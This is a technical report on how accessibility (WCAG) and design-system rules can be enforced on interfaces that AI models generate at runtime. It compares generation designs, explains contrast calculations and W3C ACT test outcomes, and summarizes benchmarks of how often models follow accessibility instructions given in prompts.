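# Enforcing accessibility and design rules on interfaces that AI generates at runtime

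## What is a runtime-generated interface, and where can a rule be enforced on it?

A generative user interface (generative UI) is an interface that an AI model composes or codes when the user asks, rather than one that developers built beforehand. Someone who asks a chatbot to compare three phones might get a sortable table with filters instead of paragraphs of text, and someone who wants to book a restaurant might get a form with a date picker. The model makes the screen for that one request, and the user is the first person to see it.

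Large products now generate interfaces at runtime. *Google's Generated Interfaces Could Compete With Tool Pages* (Southern, 2026) reports that AI Overviews, the generated summaries in Google Search, can build interactive tools inside the search page. In October 2026, OpenAI began rolling out a ChatGPT feature called Intelligent UI, which combines text with graphics, buttons, forms and charts. Both free and paying users are getting it, according to *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-6 To All ChatGPT Users, Adds New 'Intelligent UI'* (Kanchwala, 2026).

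Developers also use models to write interface code that they review before shipping. *MulFCoder* (2026), for example, presents a system that turns pictures of a screen into code for React, Vue and Angular, three common toolkits for building web interfaces. It warns in its impact statement that code can compile without being accessible, and recommends the usual review and testing before deployment. A tester can then try the page with a keyboard and send it back for changes before users see it. In generative UI, the model may well write the same code, but users see it immediately or within a few seconds, without anyone reviewing it first.

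Some researchers reserve the term "generative UI" for systems where the model writes the interface itself, and use another word for systems where it only fills in ready-made parts. *ABRA* (2026) calls the second kind "composable" and includes Google's A2UI in it, though Google describes A2UI as a protocol for generative UI. The wider sense, which covers both kinds, is more useful for discussing rules because nobody reviews the finished screen in either.

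### Three designs

The most permissive design lets the model write a whole web page. *Generative UI* (Leviathan, Valevski et al., 2026) describes a Google Research system of this kind. A server gives the model tools, chiefly web search and image generation. Long instructions set out the goal, a planning procedure, worked examples and technical requirements. The paper includes an example from an early prototype, about 3,000 words long, that requires the model to interpret the query, plan an application, run searches, brainstorm about twelve features and discard the weak ones before writing the page. Small programs called post-processors then patch common faults, such as broken styling directives or icons that do not exist. The user's browser renders the result as is.

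To evaluate the system, the team sampled 100 prompts from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbot answers, and dropped eight of them. Human raters then chose between pairs of results. They preferred the generated page to a standard markdown answer (formatted text with headings, lists and tables) 82.8% of the time, and preferred the markdown 13.9% of the time. On a separate set of 100 information-seeking prompts, the generated page won 90.5% of comparisons. Raters preferred pages made by freelance web developers in 50.0% of cases and the model's pages in 35.3%. The developers spent three to five hours on each page and earned $100 to $130 for it. Raters saw pages generated in advance, so their preferences don't reflect the wait for a page, which is often a minute or two for a real user.

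The paper and its appendices barely mention accessibility. The prototype prompt has one relevant instruction: "Always include a descriptive 'alt' attribute." (The alt attribute holds text that stands in for an image when someone cannot see it.) The prompt does not cover keyboard operation, color contrast, form labels or heading order. None of the nine post-processors on the published list deals with accessibility. The brief for the freelance developers specified "visually stunning" pages that adapt to every screen size but did not mention accessibility. The evaluation recorded only preferences, so the 82.8% does not measure whether a blind person could use the pages. Google released the developers' pages as a reference set for future work, but they are not an accessibility benchmark.

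For example, one of the paper's showcase results is a fractal explorer with two linked drawing areas, where moving the mouse over one image changes the other. A browser treats each drawing area as a block of pixels with no internal structure, and the description mentions no keyboard equivalent. A rater using a mouse could still reasonably rate it highly. Google's current products may run on better instructions than this early prototype did.

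A2UI (Agent to UI) is at the opposite end, because the model writes no code. An app's developer registers a component catalog, which is a fixed list of interface parts and their permitted properties. The model sends data that names parts from the list, and the app draws them with its own code. In a restaurant booking example from A2UI's documentation, the model's message lists four parts: a text reading "Book Your Table", a date and time input, a text reading "Confirm", and a button that refers to the "Confirm" text by its identifier and has the action name `confirm_booking`. Another message fills in the date. Neither message specifies a color or font, and the same data can produce a web form in a browser and a native form on a phone.

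Security was Google's main argument when it made the project public. Running code that a model has written is risky, so in Google's *Introducing A2UI* (2025) the agent may request only components that the app's developer has approved. The same post claims that the resulting interface inherits the host app's accessibility features "perfectly", which seems too strong. The date input in the documentation's example has no text label, so an app could draw the date picker correctly and still have no specific name to announce for it. The first stable version came out in November 2026. Motwani's *A2UI 1.0* (2026) lists accessibility support among the additions to the protocol, along with developer kits that correct errors in the model's messages.

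UI4A aims to keep the freedom of code while avoiding some of its hazards. *Macaron-V1* (2026), a technical report from the company Mind Lab on its open models, describes the system and argues that whole-page generation brings in every failure of raw web development, while a catalog limits what the model can show. In UI4A the model writes ordinary front-end code and imports components from a curated registry or from public libraries such as Radix, which have built-in keyboard handling. Limits apply when the code runs. Each user gesture becomes a structured record with four fields: the surface it came from, the data it read, whether it runs locally or goes to the agent, and what must be hidden from the model. The runtime then decides whether to run the action, ask the user or pass it on. On 48 internal test cases, UI4A took about 672 tokens of output (the word fragments that models produce),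 against about 1,224 for raw HTML.

None of those four fields covers a control's name or color, and the model may still write raw HTML and CSS when a case requires it. So a well-made component helps only the screens that import it. *When Interfaces Speak* (2026) describes another component-code system. One agent looks up the available options in up to five queries, and a second agent then writes a single React component for the request.

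### How a screen reader user meets a page

A screen reader is software that speaks an interface aloud or sends it to a braille display. It relies on the accessibility tree, a structure the browser builds from the page's code, rather than the image sighted people see. A control's entry in the tree has a role (such as button, link or checkbox), an accessible name (the text the screen reader announces), and sometimes a state such as "checked" or "expanded".

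Suppose a model has to put a Confirm button on the booking form. It could write either of these lines:

```html
<button onclick="confirmBooking()">Confirm</button>

<div class="btn" onclick="confirmBooking()">Confirm</div>
```

With suitable styling, the two look the same, and a mouse click does the same thing on both. For the `button` element, the browser creates an entry with the role "button" and the name "Confirm". The user can reach the button with the Tab key and press it with Enter or the space bar. A screen reader announces something like "Confirm, button" and includes the button when the user asks for a list of the buttons on the page.

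A `div` is a container with no meaning of its own, so the browser passes "Confirm" to screen readers as plain text, without a button role. Tab skips it, and no key activates it. Some screen readers add the word "clickable", but a user who relies on the keyboard has no ordinary way to finish the booking.

Developers can patch the `div` with ARIA, a set of HTML attributes that set an element's role, name or state in the accessibility tree. Adding `role="button"` corrects only what the screen reader announces. The element also needs a `tabindex` attribute so that users can reach it with Tab, and a script that responds to Enter and the space bar. A model that adds only the role arguably makes matters worse, because the screen reader then announces a button that keyboard users cannot press.

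In Google's whole-page design, the model makes this choice again for every control on every page. In an A2UI app, a developer makes it once, when writing the app's button. With UI4A, who makes the choice depends on whether the model imports a button or writes its own.

Programs have started to use the accessibility tree as well. The tests in *When Interfaces Speak* include a simulated user, a program that receives a text snapshot of the tree and the component's source code, then operates the screen by script.

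### The rules: WCAG and design systems

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which maintains the web's technical standards, publishes the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), and most accessibility laws rely on them. WCAG's four principles are that content must be perceivable (available to some sense the user has), operable (by keyboard, for instance), understandable, and robust enough for assistive technology to interpret.

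The principles are divided into 13 guidelines, and the guidelines into success criteria, which are the parts that people test. Version 2.2, from October 2023, has 86 success criteria: 31 at level A, 24 at level AA and 31 at level AAA. Laws usually require levels A and AA, a total of 55 criteria. The clickable `div` fails two level A criteria, 2.1.1 (everything must work from a keyboard) and 4.1.2 (every control must expose its name and role). An informative image without alt text fails 1.1.1, also at level A. Criterion 1.4.3, at level AA, requires a contrast between text and background of at least 4.5 to 1, or 3 to 1 for large text.

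These criteria describe outcomes without prescribing code. Criterion 2.1.1 requires whatever the author builds to work from a keyboard, but it doesn't forbid using a `div`. A program therefore cannot enforce WCAG by banning certain strings in the model's output. Conformance requires meeting every applicable criterion at the stated level, as well as WCAG's other conditions, including that the whole page meet that level.

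Companies add their own rules through a design system, which is a set of approved components and styles with rules for using them. Its smallest units are design tokens, which are named values. For example, `color-text-danger` might stand for a particular red, and `space-4` for a gap of 16 pixels. The rule is to use the name, never the raw value. If a model writes the red as a color code instead, the screen will look right at first but keep the old red when the company changes it.

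The two sets of rules can conflict. If a company's approved palette pairs light gray text with a white background, a model that follows the design system will break WCAG criterion 1.4.3. Unlike WCAG, design systems are often private and change frequently. A model's training data probably included a lot of WCAG material, but may not have included the company's design tokens.

### Hard and soft constraints

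A hard constraint is a rule that every displayed interface must satisfy. If an output breaks the rule, the system blocks it, repairs it or replaces it with something else, such as a plain text answer. A soft constraint is a preference, so the system favors interfaces that meet it but still displays ones that don't.

A rule's wording does not determine whether it is a soft constraint. Google's prototype prompt uses "MANDATORY" and "FORBIDDEN" throughout, but the consequences of breaking its rules differ. The model must enclose the page in code markers, and according to the prompt, the application will break if they are missing. The alt text instruction begins with "Always", but it is a soft constraint in practice because no post-processor on the published list checks for missing alt text and the browser would display the page without it.

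### Six points of enforcement

A rule can act at six points between the making of the model and the aftermath of a displayed screen.

1. Training can make violations rarer on every request, but it cannot exclude a violation on any particular one, and it cannot cover a company rule that somebody writes next month.
2. A prompt can carry any rule that someone is able to put into words, including next month's, though nothing stops the model from ignoring it.
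3. The output format can shut out whole classes of error, since a program can test the model's data against a schema (a formal description of permitted data) and reject unknown components or raw code; it cannot tell whether a button's label makes sense.
4. Component code that a developer wrote correctly once removes the `div` problem from every screen that uses it, and does nothing for a screen that bypasses it or feeds it bad text.
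5. A check before display can hold back a finished screen with a detectable fault, including faults that arise only from the combination of parts, but it misses whatever its rules cannot decide.
6. Monitoring afterwards can reveal faults that recur, from logs and complaints, too late for the people who met them first.

Training and prompting can therefore yield only soft constraints, however well they work. Leviathan and colleagues found that better models produced fewer errors. On the LMArena prompts, 60% of outputs had errors with Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, 29% with Gemini 2.0 Flash, and none with Gemini 2.5 Flash or the stronger models they tried. But these were general output errors, and a page can run without any error and still be full of clickable `div`s. Monitoring only for crashes misses such problems too. For example, one of Google's post-processors adds a script that reports errors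 from the user's browser, but a missing label does not trigger an error.

Hard constraints have to come from the output format, the component code or the check before display. How many of these are available depends on the design.

| Design | What the model produces | Who codes the button | Where a rule can be made hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole page (Google's system) | HTML, CSS and JavaScript | The model | Check before display |
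| Component catalog (A2UI) | Data that names approved parts | The app's developer | Output format, component code, check before display |
| Component code (UI4A) | Front-end code with imports | A library's developer, or the model if it writes raw HTML | Component code for imported parts, check before display |

The same rule can be applied at more than one point. *Affora* (2026) presents a design system for interfaces that AI agents operate. Its rules serve both as instructions for the agents that write the code and as automated checks on the result. The paper treats passing these checks as a minimum, because an interface can have the required properties and the task can still fail for other reasons.

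The check before display is the only point where all three designs can strictly enforce a rule, but it can delay the interface. A minute or two is a long wait, so Google's system can stream the page, which lets people start using it while the model is still writing and cuts the delay by about half. A2UI and UI4A also show partial screens. But a check on the whole page can't run until the model finishes writing it, and by then a user may already have been stuck at the Confirm button for half a minute. A system that streams has to check each part as it arrives or give up some of the speed.

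## Which accessibility and design rules can a machine decide?

A check before display can enforce only the rules that a program can decide, and W3C did not write WCAG for programs to apply. Criterion 1.1.1, for example, requires a text alternative that "serves the equivalent purpose" of an image. A program can check almost instantly whether an image has alt text, but whether the text serves that purpose depends on what the image shows and why it is on the page.

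Rules fall into three classes, according to what a program has to examine.

| What decides the rule | Accessibility examples | Design examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The markup (the page's code) | An image has an alt attribute | A color is an approved token |
| The rendered page in a given state | Text stands out against a gradient; buttons are large enough to tap; keyboard focus can leave every control; content fits a narrow window | The visible gap between two cards is on the spacing scale |
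| The meaning of the content | Alt text describes the image; a link's purpose is clear | The most prominent button carries the main action |

### Markup

W3C publishes test procedures for many of its criteria. One of the simplest, *Image has non-empty accessible name*, passes an image if it has a name or is marked as decorative. An image with the alt text "W3C logo" passes, and an image with no alt attribute fails. An image with an empty attribute (`alt=""`) also passes, because that is the standard way to mark an image as decorative. A model could therefore pass this test by writing `alt=""` on every image, including charts that blind users need described.

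Reading the code is not always enough to check even simple rules, because scripts can change a page after it loads. Yadav (2026), in *Runtime BiDi Structural Verification Catches Right-to-Left Layout Defects*, studied pages in Arabic and Hebrew, where the layout should mirror the English one. Six small test pages each had a defect in a stylesheet, an element's own style attribute or a script. Stylelint, a program that reads stylesheets without rendering them, found two of the six. The accessibility checker axe-core found none, because it has no rule about direction. Yadav's detector, which inspects the page inside a browser, found all six. Yadav built those pages to test the detector, but the detector also found 13 of 14 real bugs reconstructed from the history of two component libraries.

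Rendering can also remove information that a check needs. When a browser draws a page, it turns the token `color-text-danger` into a plain red value, and the result is identical if the model typed that red as a raw color code. Yadav found the same problem with borders. In Arabic text, a border correctly placed at the end of the line and a border wrongly fixed to the left both render as a left border, and the mode that checks a single rendering flagged all four correct borders. A token check therefore has to read the styles as the model wrote them, preferably after the scripts have run.

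### The rendered page

Criterion 2.5.8 (level AA) sets a minimum size for targets, the areas that respond to a click or tap. W3C's *Understanding SC 2.5.8* gives the minimum as 24 by 24 CSS pixels, a unit of length that does not depend on the screen's density. Smaller targets can pass if they have enough space around them. To test this, a program centers a circle 24 pixels across on each undersized target and checks that no circle overlaps another target or another undersized target's circle. In a row of 20-pixel buttons with 4-pixel gaps, the centers are 24 pixels apart, so the circles only touch and the row passes. Without the gaps, the centers are 20 pixels apart, so the circles overlap and the row fails.

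A program can check all of that by measuring, but two of the criterion's other exceptions call for judgment. A small target is exempt if another control on the page does the same job, or if its size and position are essential, as with crowded pins on a map. So a program that finds a small, cramped target can't always tell whether the target breaks the criterion.

To check for keyboard traps (criterion 2.1.2, level A), the program has to operate the page. It presses Tab repeatedly, records which control has focus, and looks for a control that focus never leaves. A date picker may trap the user only once it is open, so the program has to test that state too. Each independent show-and-hide switch doubles the number of states, so a page with ten of them has 1,024 combinations. If leaving a control takes an unusual key, the page must tell the user which one, so the program would also have to understand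 the instructions.

Reflow (criterion 1.4.10, level AA) requires most content to fit a window 320 CSS pixels wide without sideways scrolling and without loss of information or functionality. A program can easily measure whether the content is too wide, but can less easily determine whether something that disappeared at that width mattered.

### Meaning

W3C's *Image accessible name is descriptive* includes an example of a W3C logo with the alt text "ERCIM logo", which names a different organization. The image passes the test for a non-empty name but fails this one. Link text can also be present but uninformative. Under criterion 2.4.4 (level A), a user must be able to work out a link's purpose from its text, alone or together with its context in the code. A "Details" link may be clear in a paragraph about refunds but useless in a bare list of five identical links.

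Coded checks can sometimes pick out suspicious cases. W3C's proposed rule *Image filename is accessible name for image* finds alt text that merely repeats the image's filename, such as `IMG_0412.jpg`, and flags it for a human tester. *Large Language Models for Web Accessibility* (Aljedaani and Mollik, 2026) reports that earlier reviews consistently found that automated tools handle context and meaning poorly. A model judge could replace the tester, but it would also make errors.

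### The contrast rule in full

Contrast is the most mathematical of the common accessibility rules. W3C's *Understanding SC 1.4.3 Contrast (Minimum) (Level AA)* defines it through relative luminance, the brightness of a color on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. A screen color has red, green and blue channels, each a number from 0 to 255. The calculation divides each channel by 255, undoes the curve that screens apply to brightness, and adds the results with weights:

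```
c      = channel / 255
lin(c) = c / 12.92                       if c ≤ 0.04045
lin(c) = ((c + 0.055) / 1.055) ^ 2.4     otherwise

L = 0.2126 × lin(red) + 0.7152 × lin(green) + 0.0722 × lin(blue)

contrast = (L1 + 0.05) / (L2 + 0.05)
```

L1 is the luminance of the lighter color and L2 that of the darker one. The added 0.05 allows for stray light on the screen. Black on white gives 1.05 / 0.05, or 21 to 1, the highest possible contrast. Green has by far the largest weight, so pure green has a much higher luminance than pure blue.

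Text in the gray `#767676` passes on a white background. Each channel is 76 in hexadecimal, which is 118 in decimal. Dividing by 255 gives 0.4627, which the second line of the formula converts to 0.1812. The weights add up to 1, so the gray's luminance is also 0.1812. The contrast is 1.05 / 0.2312, or about 4.54 to 1. The next gray, `#777777`, fails, though few people could tell the two apart. Its channels are 119 and its luminance is 0.1845, so its contrast is 1.05 / 0.2345, or about 4.48 to 1. This can't be rounded up to pass, because W3C specifies that even 4.499 does not meet the threshold.

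The 4.5 to 1 contrast threshold is based on older display standards, which set 3 to 1 as the minimum for people with ordinary vision, and on evidence of vision loss. People with 20/40 vision, which is typical at about age 80, lose contrast sensitivity by a factor of roughly 1.5, so multiplying the older minimum by 1.5 to compensate gives 4.5 to 1.

Large text needs a contrast ratio of only 3 to 1, because thicker strokes are easier to read. Text counts as large from 18 points (24 CSS pixels), or from 14 points (about 18.5 CSS pixels) if it is bold. So `#777777` on white is acceptable for a 24-pixel heading but not for body text. Disabled controls are exempt. If a form's Confirm button stays gray until the user fills in the required fields, its label has no contrast requirement until the button is enabled, when it must reach 4.5 to 1.

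To check contrast, a program needs the text and background colors, the font's size and weight, and the state of the control. A browser can supply all of these when the background is plain, but a gradient or photograph has no single color to put into the contrast formula.

### What a pass and a fail mean

W3C's *Accessibility Conformance Testing (ACT) Rules Format 1.1* (2026) sets out a standard way to write such tests. An ACT rule has a part called applicability, which specifies what to test, and one or more expectations, which specify what must be true of each thing tested. Both have to be unambiguous. "Headings", for instance, could mean elements with a heading tag, elements with a heading role, or text that works as a heading for the reader, so the rule's author must specify which.

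W3C's contrast rule, *Text has minimum contrast*, applies to every visible character of text in an HTML element, except in disabled controls. For each character, the highest contrast between any of its pixels and any pixel of the background around it must be at least 4.5 to 1, or 3 to 1 for large text. The rule handles gradients and photographs by testing only the pair of pixels with the most contrast. If that pair has too little contrast, all the others do too, and the text certainly fails. But a letter that lies half on black and half on gray can pass even though half of it is unreadable. W3C explains that there is no clear method for judging legibility when only some of the pixels have enough contrast.

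Testing produces one of five outcomes:

- **Passed**: the item meets every expectation.
- **Failed**: it misses at least one.
- **Inapplicable**: the page contains nothing of the kind the rule covers.
- **Can't tell**: the tester could not settle whether the rule applies or whether the item meets it.
- **Untested**: nobody ran the test.

Each rule also states what its outcomes imply for WCAG. For the contrast rule, any failure means the page does not satisfy criterion 1.4.3. If every character passes, or the rule is inapplicable, the criterion "needs further testing". Both image rules above have the same asymmetry. W3C's *About ACT Rules* explains that this is because each rule looks for one kind of failure, while a criterion usually covers several. For example, a rule may check that a table cell has a header without checking that it is the right header.

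Content can fail a rule and still satisfy WCAG if the rule's assumptions don't hold. The contrast rule ignores the exemption for logos, so a company name set as ordinary text could fail it and still conform. Content that fails a rule may also conform if the site offers an accessible alternative version. These cases are narrow, though, so a system that blocks a screen because of a failed rule will usually be right.

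A clean result is weaker evidence. An almost blank page has few failures because most rules have nothing to apply to. The contrast rule also skips text that a script paints onto a drawing area, like those in Google's fractal explorer, because the browser has no text there to examine. W3C's *All ACT Rules* lists no rule for 48 of WCAG's 86 criteria, including 24 of the 55 at levels A and AA. A program may still be able to check part of a criterion that has no rule. Target size, for example, has none, but its spacing test is simple geometry. How many real failures the checkers find has to be measured separately.

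Some checkers mark which of their results are uncertain. IBM's tool separates confirmed violations from potential ones and from issues that need human judgment, according to *Human or LLM?* (Suh, Tafreshipour and colleagues, 2025). The paper compares model-written and human-written websites and counts only the confirmed violations, which is reasonable for a study but leaves the uncertain cases unresolved.

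In an ordinary audit, a person reviews those cases. Nobody reviews an interface generated at runtime before it appears, so whoever runs the system must decide in advance what happens when a check is inconclusive. If inconclusive results block the screen, the system will block almost every page with an informative image, since no coded check can confirm that the alt text is right. If they don't, the rule is only a soft constraint. Rules about meaning can become hard constraints only if something other than a coded check decides them, or if the system avoids the content they apply to.

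### Checking every window size at once

A rendered check normally covers one window, but users view pages in many. Guo, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Does It Render Everywhere?*, had eight AI tools rebuild existing web pages from screenshots and opened the results in nine combinations of browser and device. Of the 203 generated pages they analyzed, 139 (68%) broke in at least one combination when compared with Chrome on a Windows desktop, as did 40% of 60 pages written by people. The rate ranged from 26% to 100% across the tools, and some of the models tested are now old.

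Almost all of the broken pages failed when the device changed. Only 1.0% of generated pages failed solely because of a different browser. The most common cause, at 46%, was a missing viewport tag, the line that makes a phone lay out a page at the phone's own width. A program can detect that omission in the markup without opening the page. But other layout faults appear only at certain widths, and a tester can easily skip those widths.

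Suppose a page has a 300-pixel sidebar and a main column that needs 620 pixels. The page places them side by side in windows at least 900 pixels wide and stacks them in narrower ones. Side by side, they need 920 pixels, so windows from 900 to 919 pixels wide cut off the right edge of the main column, perhaps including the Confirm button. A tester who checks only widths of 768 and 1,280 pixels would miss the problem.

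Formal verification treats the width as an unknown, w, and checks whether any value breaks the rule. Here, a width breaks the rule if w ≥ 900 and w < 920, so 900 is a counterexample. If the developer raises the switching point to 920, the first condition becomes w ≥ 920 and no width can satisfy both, which proves that the columns fit at every width where they stand side by side.

*Verifying that web pages have accessible layout* (Panchekha, Geller and colleagues, 2018) presents VizAssert, a tool that does this for real pages. The paper introduces visual logic, a formal language for statements about layout, and a mathematical model of much of how browsers arrange a page. VizAssert checks whether a statement holds for every rendering that different screen sizes, fonts and user preferences can produce. Unlike most other methods in web accessibility, it is sound, meaning that if it verifies a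 statement, no rendering covered by the model breaks it.

The team wrote 14 statements based on accessibility and mobile usability guidelines. These require, for example, that text be large enough, that controls be visible and that heading sizes match their importance. VizAssert checked 62 professionally designed pages against the statements, finding 64 distinct errors and giving 13 false warnings.

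The proofs hold for the model of the browser, which covers much but not all of the rendering process. They also concern only layout, so a button can be provably visible and still have a meaningless label. If a script rearranges the page after a click, the new arrangement needs its own proof. Microsoft's *Verifying Web Page Layouts*, the abstract of a talk, acknowledges that VizAssert is hard to scale to large pages because it works on whole pages. A later tool, Troika, lets people divide a page into components and verify each one separately. That could suit a component catalog, whose developers could do the slow proofs before a user asks for anything, but a whole page that an AI model has just written would need its proof while the user waits.

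### Three design rules

Design systems often state their rules in a few words, such as "use only approved colors", "one primary button per screen" and "use the spacing scale". (A primary button is the most prominent one, for the main action.) A program needs more exact versions:

```
Colors:   for every color declaration d in the generated code,
          value(d) ∈ T, the set of approved color tokens

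Buttons:  the number of visible buttons b on the screen
          with variant(b) = primary is at most 1

Spacing:  for every margin, padding and gap declaration d,
          value(d) ∈ {0, 4, 8, 12, 16, 24, 32} pixels
```

In the color rule, `value(d)` must be the value as the model wrote it, because the token's name is gone after rendering. The set T must also include harmless keywords such as `transparent`. Even then, the rule can't detect a misused token. For example, a message reading "Payment received" in `color-text-danger` passes.

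The button rule could require exactly one primary button or at most one, but "at most one" is more sensible because a screen that only shows a chart may not need any. The company must also decide whether a dialog that opens over a page counts as a separate screen. If a component catalog gives each button a `variant` property in the model's output, the check can count the buttons whose variant is primary. Plain HTML has no such property, and a model can style any element to look like a primary button, so the check has to count something else, such as clickable elements with the background color reserved for primary buttons.

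The spacing rule, as written, covers the numbers in the code, which may differ from the gaps people see. Suppose one card has a 12-pixel bottom margin and the card below it has an 8-pixel top margin. Both values are on the scale. In ordinary page flow, browsers merge the two margins and the visible gap is 12 pixels. In a flexible box, a common layout container, they add up to 20, which is not on the scale. If the company cares about visible gaps, a program has to measure them on the rendered page.

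### When two rules conflict

A machine may be able to decide each rule in a set even when no interface can satisfy all of them. Suppose a company requires white labels on primary buttons in its brand orange, `#FF6600`. The orange has a luminance of about 0.308, so the contrast is 1.05 / 0.358, or about 2.94 to 1, which fails the thresholds for both normal and large text. WCAG exempts the text in a logo, but W3C states that brand guidelines do not excuse low contrast anywhere else.

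One fix is a darker orange such as `#C24E00`, which reaches about 4.79 to 1 with a white label but isn't an approved token. Another is a black label on the original orange, which reaches about 7.15 to 1 but breaks the rule about white labels. A system without instructions for choosing a fix may choose differently on each screen. It may also loop, with the contrast check rejecting the brand's orange and the token check rejecting the darker one.

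So the company has to state an order of priority. For example:

1. WCAG levels A and AA
2. Approved color tokens only
3. Brand orange on primary buttons
4. White labels on primary buttons

Under this order, the button should have a black label if black is an approved token, because black satisfies the first three rules and breaks only the last. If the company ranked white labels above brand orange, the button would need a different approved background. Only the company can choose the order, which a program can then apply.

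Conflicts between the company's palette and the contrast rule don't depend on the model's output, so the company can find them before launch. A palette with 12 text colors and 8 background colors has 96 combinations, and a program can calculate the contrast of each one. The company can then approve combinations instead of single colors. For text on a plain background, a program can check the colors in the markup against the approved combinations. Only text over images, gradients and transparent layers still needs a check on the rendered page.

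## How often do models obey accessibility rules that are only written in the prompt?

Three large tests from 2026 bear on this question, but all of them examined code that models wrote ahead of time, so applying their results to interfaces generated at runtime is an inference. In two of the tests, the model worked as a coding agent that could write files, run commands and revise its work before finishing. A system that has to show a screen within seconds gives the model less chance to do that. With the same model and instructions, runtime screens would probably do no better, although many are smaller than the websites in these tests and have fewer places for a fault.

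Aljedaani and Mollik found that the typical study of language models and web accessibility calls a single model with a carefully worded prompt. In an early example, *When LLM-Generated Code Perpetuates User Interface Accessibility Barriers*, Gurita and Vatavu (2025) tested GPT-4-turbo and Claude 3.5 Haiku, both now old. Some of their prompts simply asked for an interface, such as the homepage of a banking app. Others added explicit requirements, including a contrast of 4.5 to 1, labeled form controls and touch targets of 44 by 44 pixels. The explicit prompts reduced violations across the 80 interfaces, but barriers remained, particularly in the structure that assistive technology relies on. Much stronger models have since shown the same pattern.

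### From one sentence to a packaged skill

Microsoft's *A11y LLM Eval report*, in its May 2026 edition, covers eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each model received 32 prompts, five times each, which gives 1,280 samples for each kind of guidance. The prompts ask for seven kinds of interface, including a checkbox, a dialog, a contact form and the home page of a shop. Each comes in React and plain JavaScript versions and in two visual styles. None of the prompts mentions accessibility, so any rules reach the model separately, in one of three forms:

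- The "minimal" instruction is a single sentence: "All output MUST be accessible."
- The "basic" instructions fill a page or two. They tell the model to conform to WCAG 2.2 at level AA and to prefer native HTML elements to custom ones. They also set specific requirements for names, keyboard use, forms, contrast and narrow windows, and end with a checklist.
- A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with examples and scripts, that an agent can open when a task calls for it. With Microsoft's skill, the model builds the interface in one turn and reviews it in another.

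After each run, a program opens the result in a browser and applies axe-core's WCAG rules. It then runs extra checks that the project's contributors wrote for that kind of interface, such as whether keyboard focus moves into a newly opened dialog. A sample must pass every check in both sets, so a single caption with too little contrast fails it. Passing does not prove that the interface meets WCAG, because Microsoft's checks cover only a fraction of its requirements.

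| Guidance | Samples that passed | Input tokens per sample | Calls to the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 12% | 69,869 | 4.3 |
| Minimal | 37% | 77,703 | 4.8 |
| Basic | 60% | 104,678 | 5.5 |
| Skill, building turn | 82% | 186,584 | 8.3 |
| Skill, review turn | 86% | 383,001 | 11.6 |

The one-sentence instruction gave the largest gain relative to the input it added, tripling the pass rate with about 11% more input. The review turn gave the smallest, adding only four percentage points while using twice as much input as the building turn. That may still be worthwhile for a developer writing code to ship next week, but a user waiting for a booking form would have to wait for a dozen more calls to the model.

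Even 86% is low for a rule that every displayed screen must satisfy. If each screen passed independently at that rate, a user who viewed five screens would have a 47% chance of seeing only ones that pass.

The averages also hide large differences between models:

| Model | No guidance | Minimal | Basic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 18% | 64% | 89% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15% | 38% | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 25% | 46% | 81% |
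| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 8% | 53% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14% | 42% | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 6% | 31% | 49% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3% | 11% | 19% |

Every model improved with each step, but with the same page of rules, one model scored 19% and another 89%. A company that tests its instructions on one model and then switches to a cheaper one could lose most of the benefit, even if the instructions stay the same. The ranking of the top models is uncertain because Microsoft estimates that the test can reliably detect only gaps of at least about 16 percentage points between two models. All three makers have since released newer models.

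Small differences in the request also affected the results. Without guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 passed on nine of ten samples of the plain JavaScript contact form when the form had an error message, and on none of ten when it did not.

### Which rules respond to a prompt

Some failures nearly disappeared when the model received the one-sentence instruction, while others barely changed. The table pools Microsoft's results across the four versions of each interface, except for the contrast figures, which cover all 1,280 samples.

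| Failure | No guidance | Minimal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A shopping page has no skip link | 100% | 34% |
| A group of checkboxes has no accessible label | 66% | 18% |
| A dialog leaves the page behind it exposed while open | 81% | 66% |
| Some text has too little contrast | 42% | 35% |

A skip link lets keyboard users jump past the navigation to the main content. None of the 160 shopping pages generated without guidance had one. Adding a single sentence of guidance to the prompt raised the share to about two thirds, even though the sentence did not mention skip links. The models could evidently add skip links already, but did not until something in the prompt called for it.

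Contrast and dialog rules are harder to follow, probably because the model can't satisfy them by adding one familiar piece of markup. For contrast, it has to choose colors that contrast enough in every combination that appears on screen. For a dialog, it has to write the dialog and also hide the rest of the page from assistive technology.

Contrast made up 89% of the WCAG failures that axe-core found in unguided samples. The next most common failures, a missing required child element and a button without a name, each occurred in 14 of the 1,280 samples. In total, axe-core's rules failed about 600 times (counting each rule once per sample), so more than half of the samples must have passed all of them. The extra checks lowered the pass rate to 12%, so contrast does not account for most of the failed samples.

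Seven of the 32 cases never passed without guidance: all four shopping pages, two groups of checkboxes and a group of radio buttons. The shopping pages failed partly because Microsoft's check is stricter than WCAG. Criterion 2.4.1 requires a way to skip repeated blocks of content, which well-marked headings or page regions can provide, but a page passes Microsoft's check only if it has a skip link.

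The tests may also overstate how well the basic instructions work. The instructions and the extra checks come from the same project, and both cover skip links, labels for groups of checkboxes and a programmatic connection between a field and its help text. The 60% therefore reflects obedience to rules that the project's contributors both wrote down and tested. The one-sentence result may be a better guide to rules missing from the instructions.

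### One component at a time

When a whole page fails, it is hard to tell whether the model, the instructions or a particular component was responsible. In *Prompt and Circumstance*, Gustafson (2026) summarizes a study he wrote with Yumeng Ma of the University of Washington and five others. To separate these possible causes, they built a testbed called PACE (Prompt Accessibility Controlled Evaluation) and used it to generate individual form components outside any page.

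The study tests 58 components with five models, three system prompts and three versions of the request, and repeats each combination ten times, for a total of 26,100 outputs. The requests describe the component in increasing detail. Ma explained at a 2026 panel that the first system prompt gives no accessibility guidance, the second adds the word "accessible", and the third turns points from WCAG into instructions (transcript published by Gustafson in *Fixing Accessibility After the Fact Is Too Late*).

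Accessibility varied with the prompt, the model, the component and the measure used to judge the output. Ma told the panel that no "magical prompt" made every model's output reliably more accessible. The component mattered because a submit button tends to be accessible by default, while a toggle switch or a field with validation and helper text is harder to make accessible. Gustafson's summary doesn't include the sizes of these effects, so it doesn't show which factor matters most.

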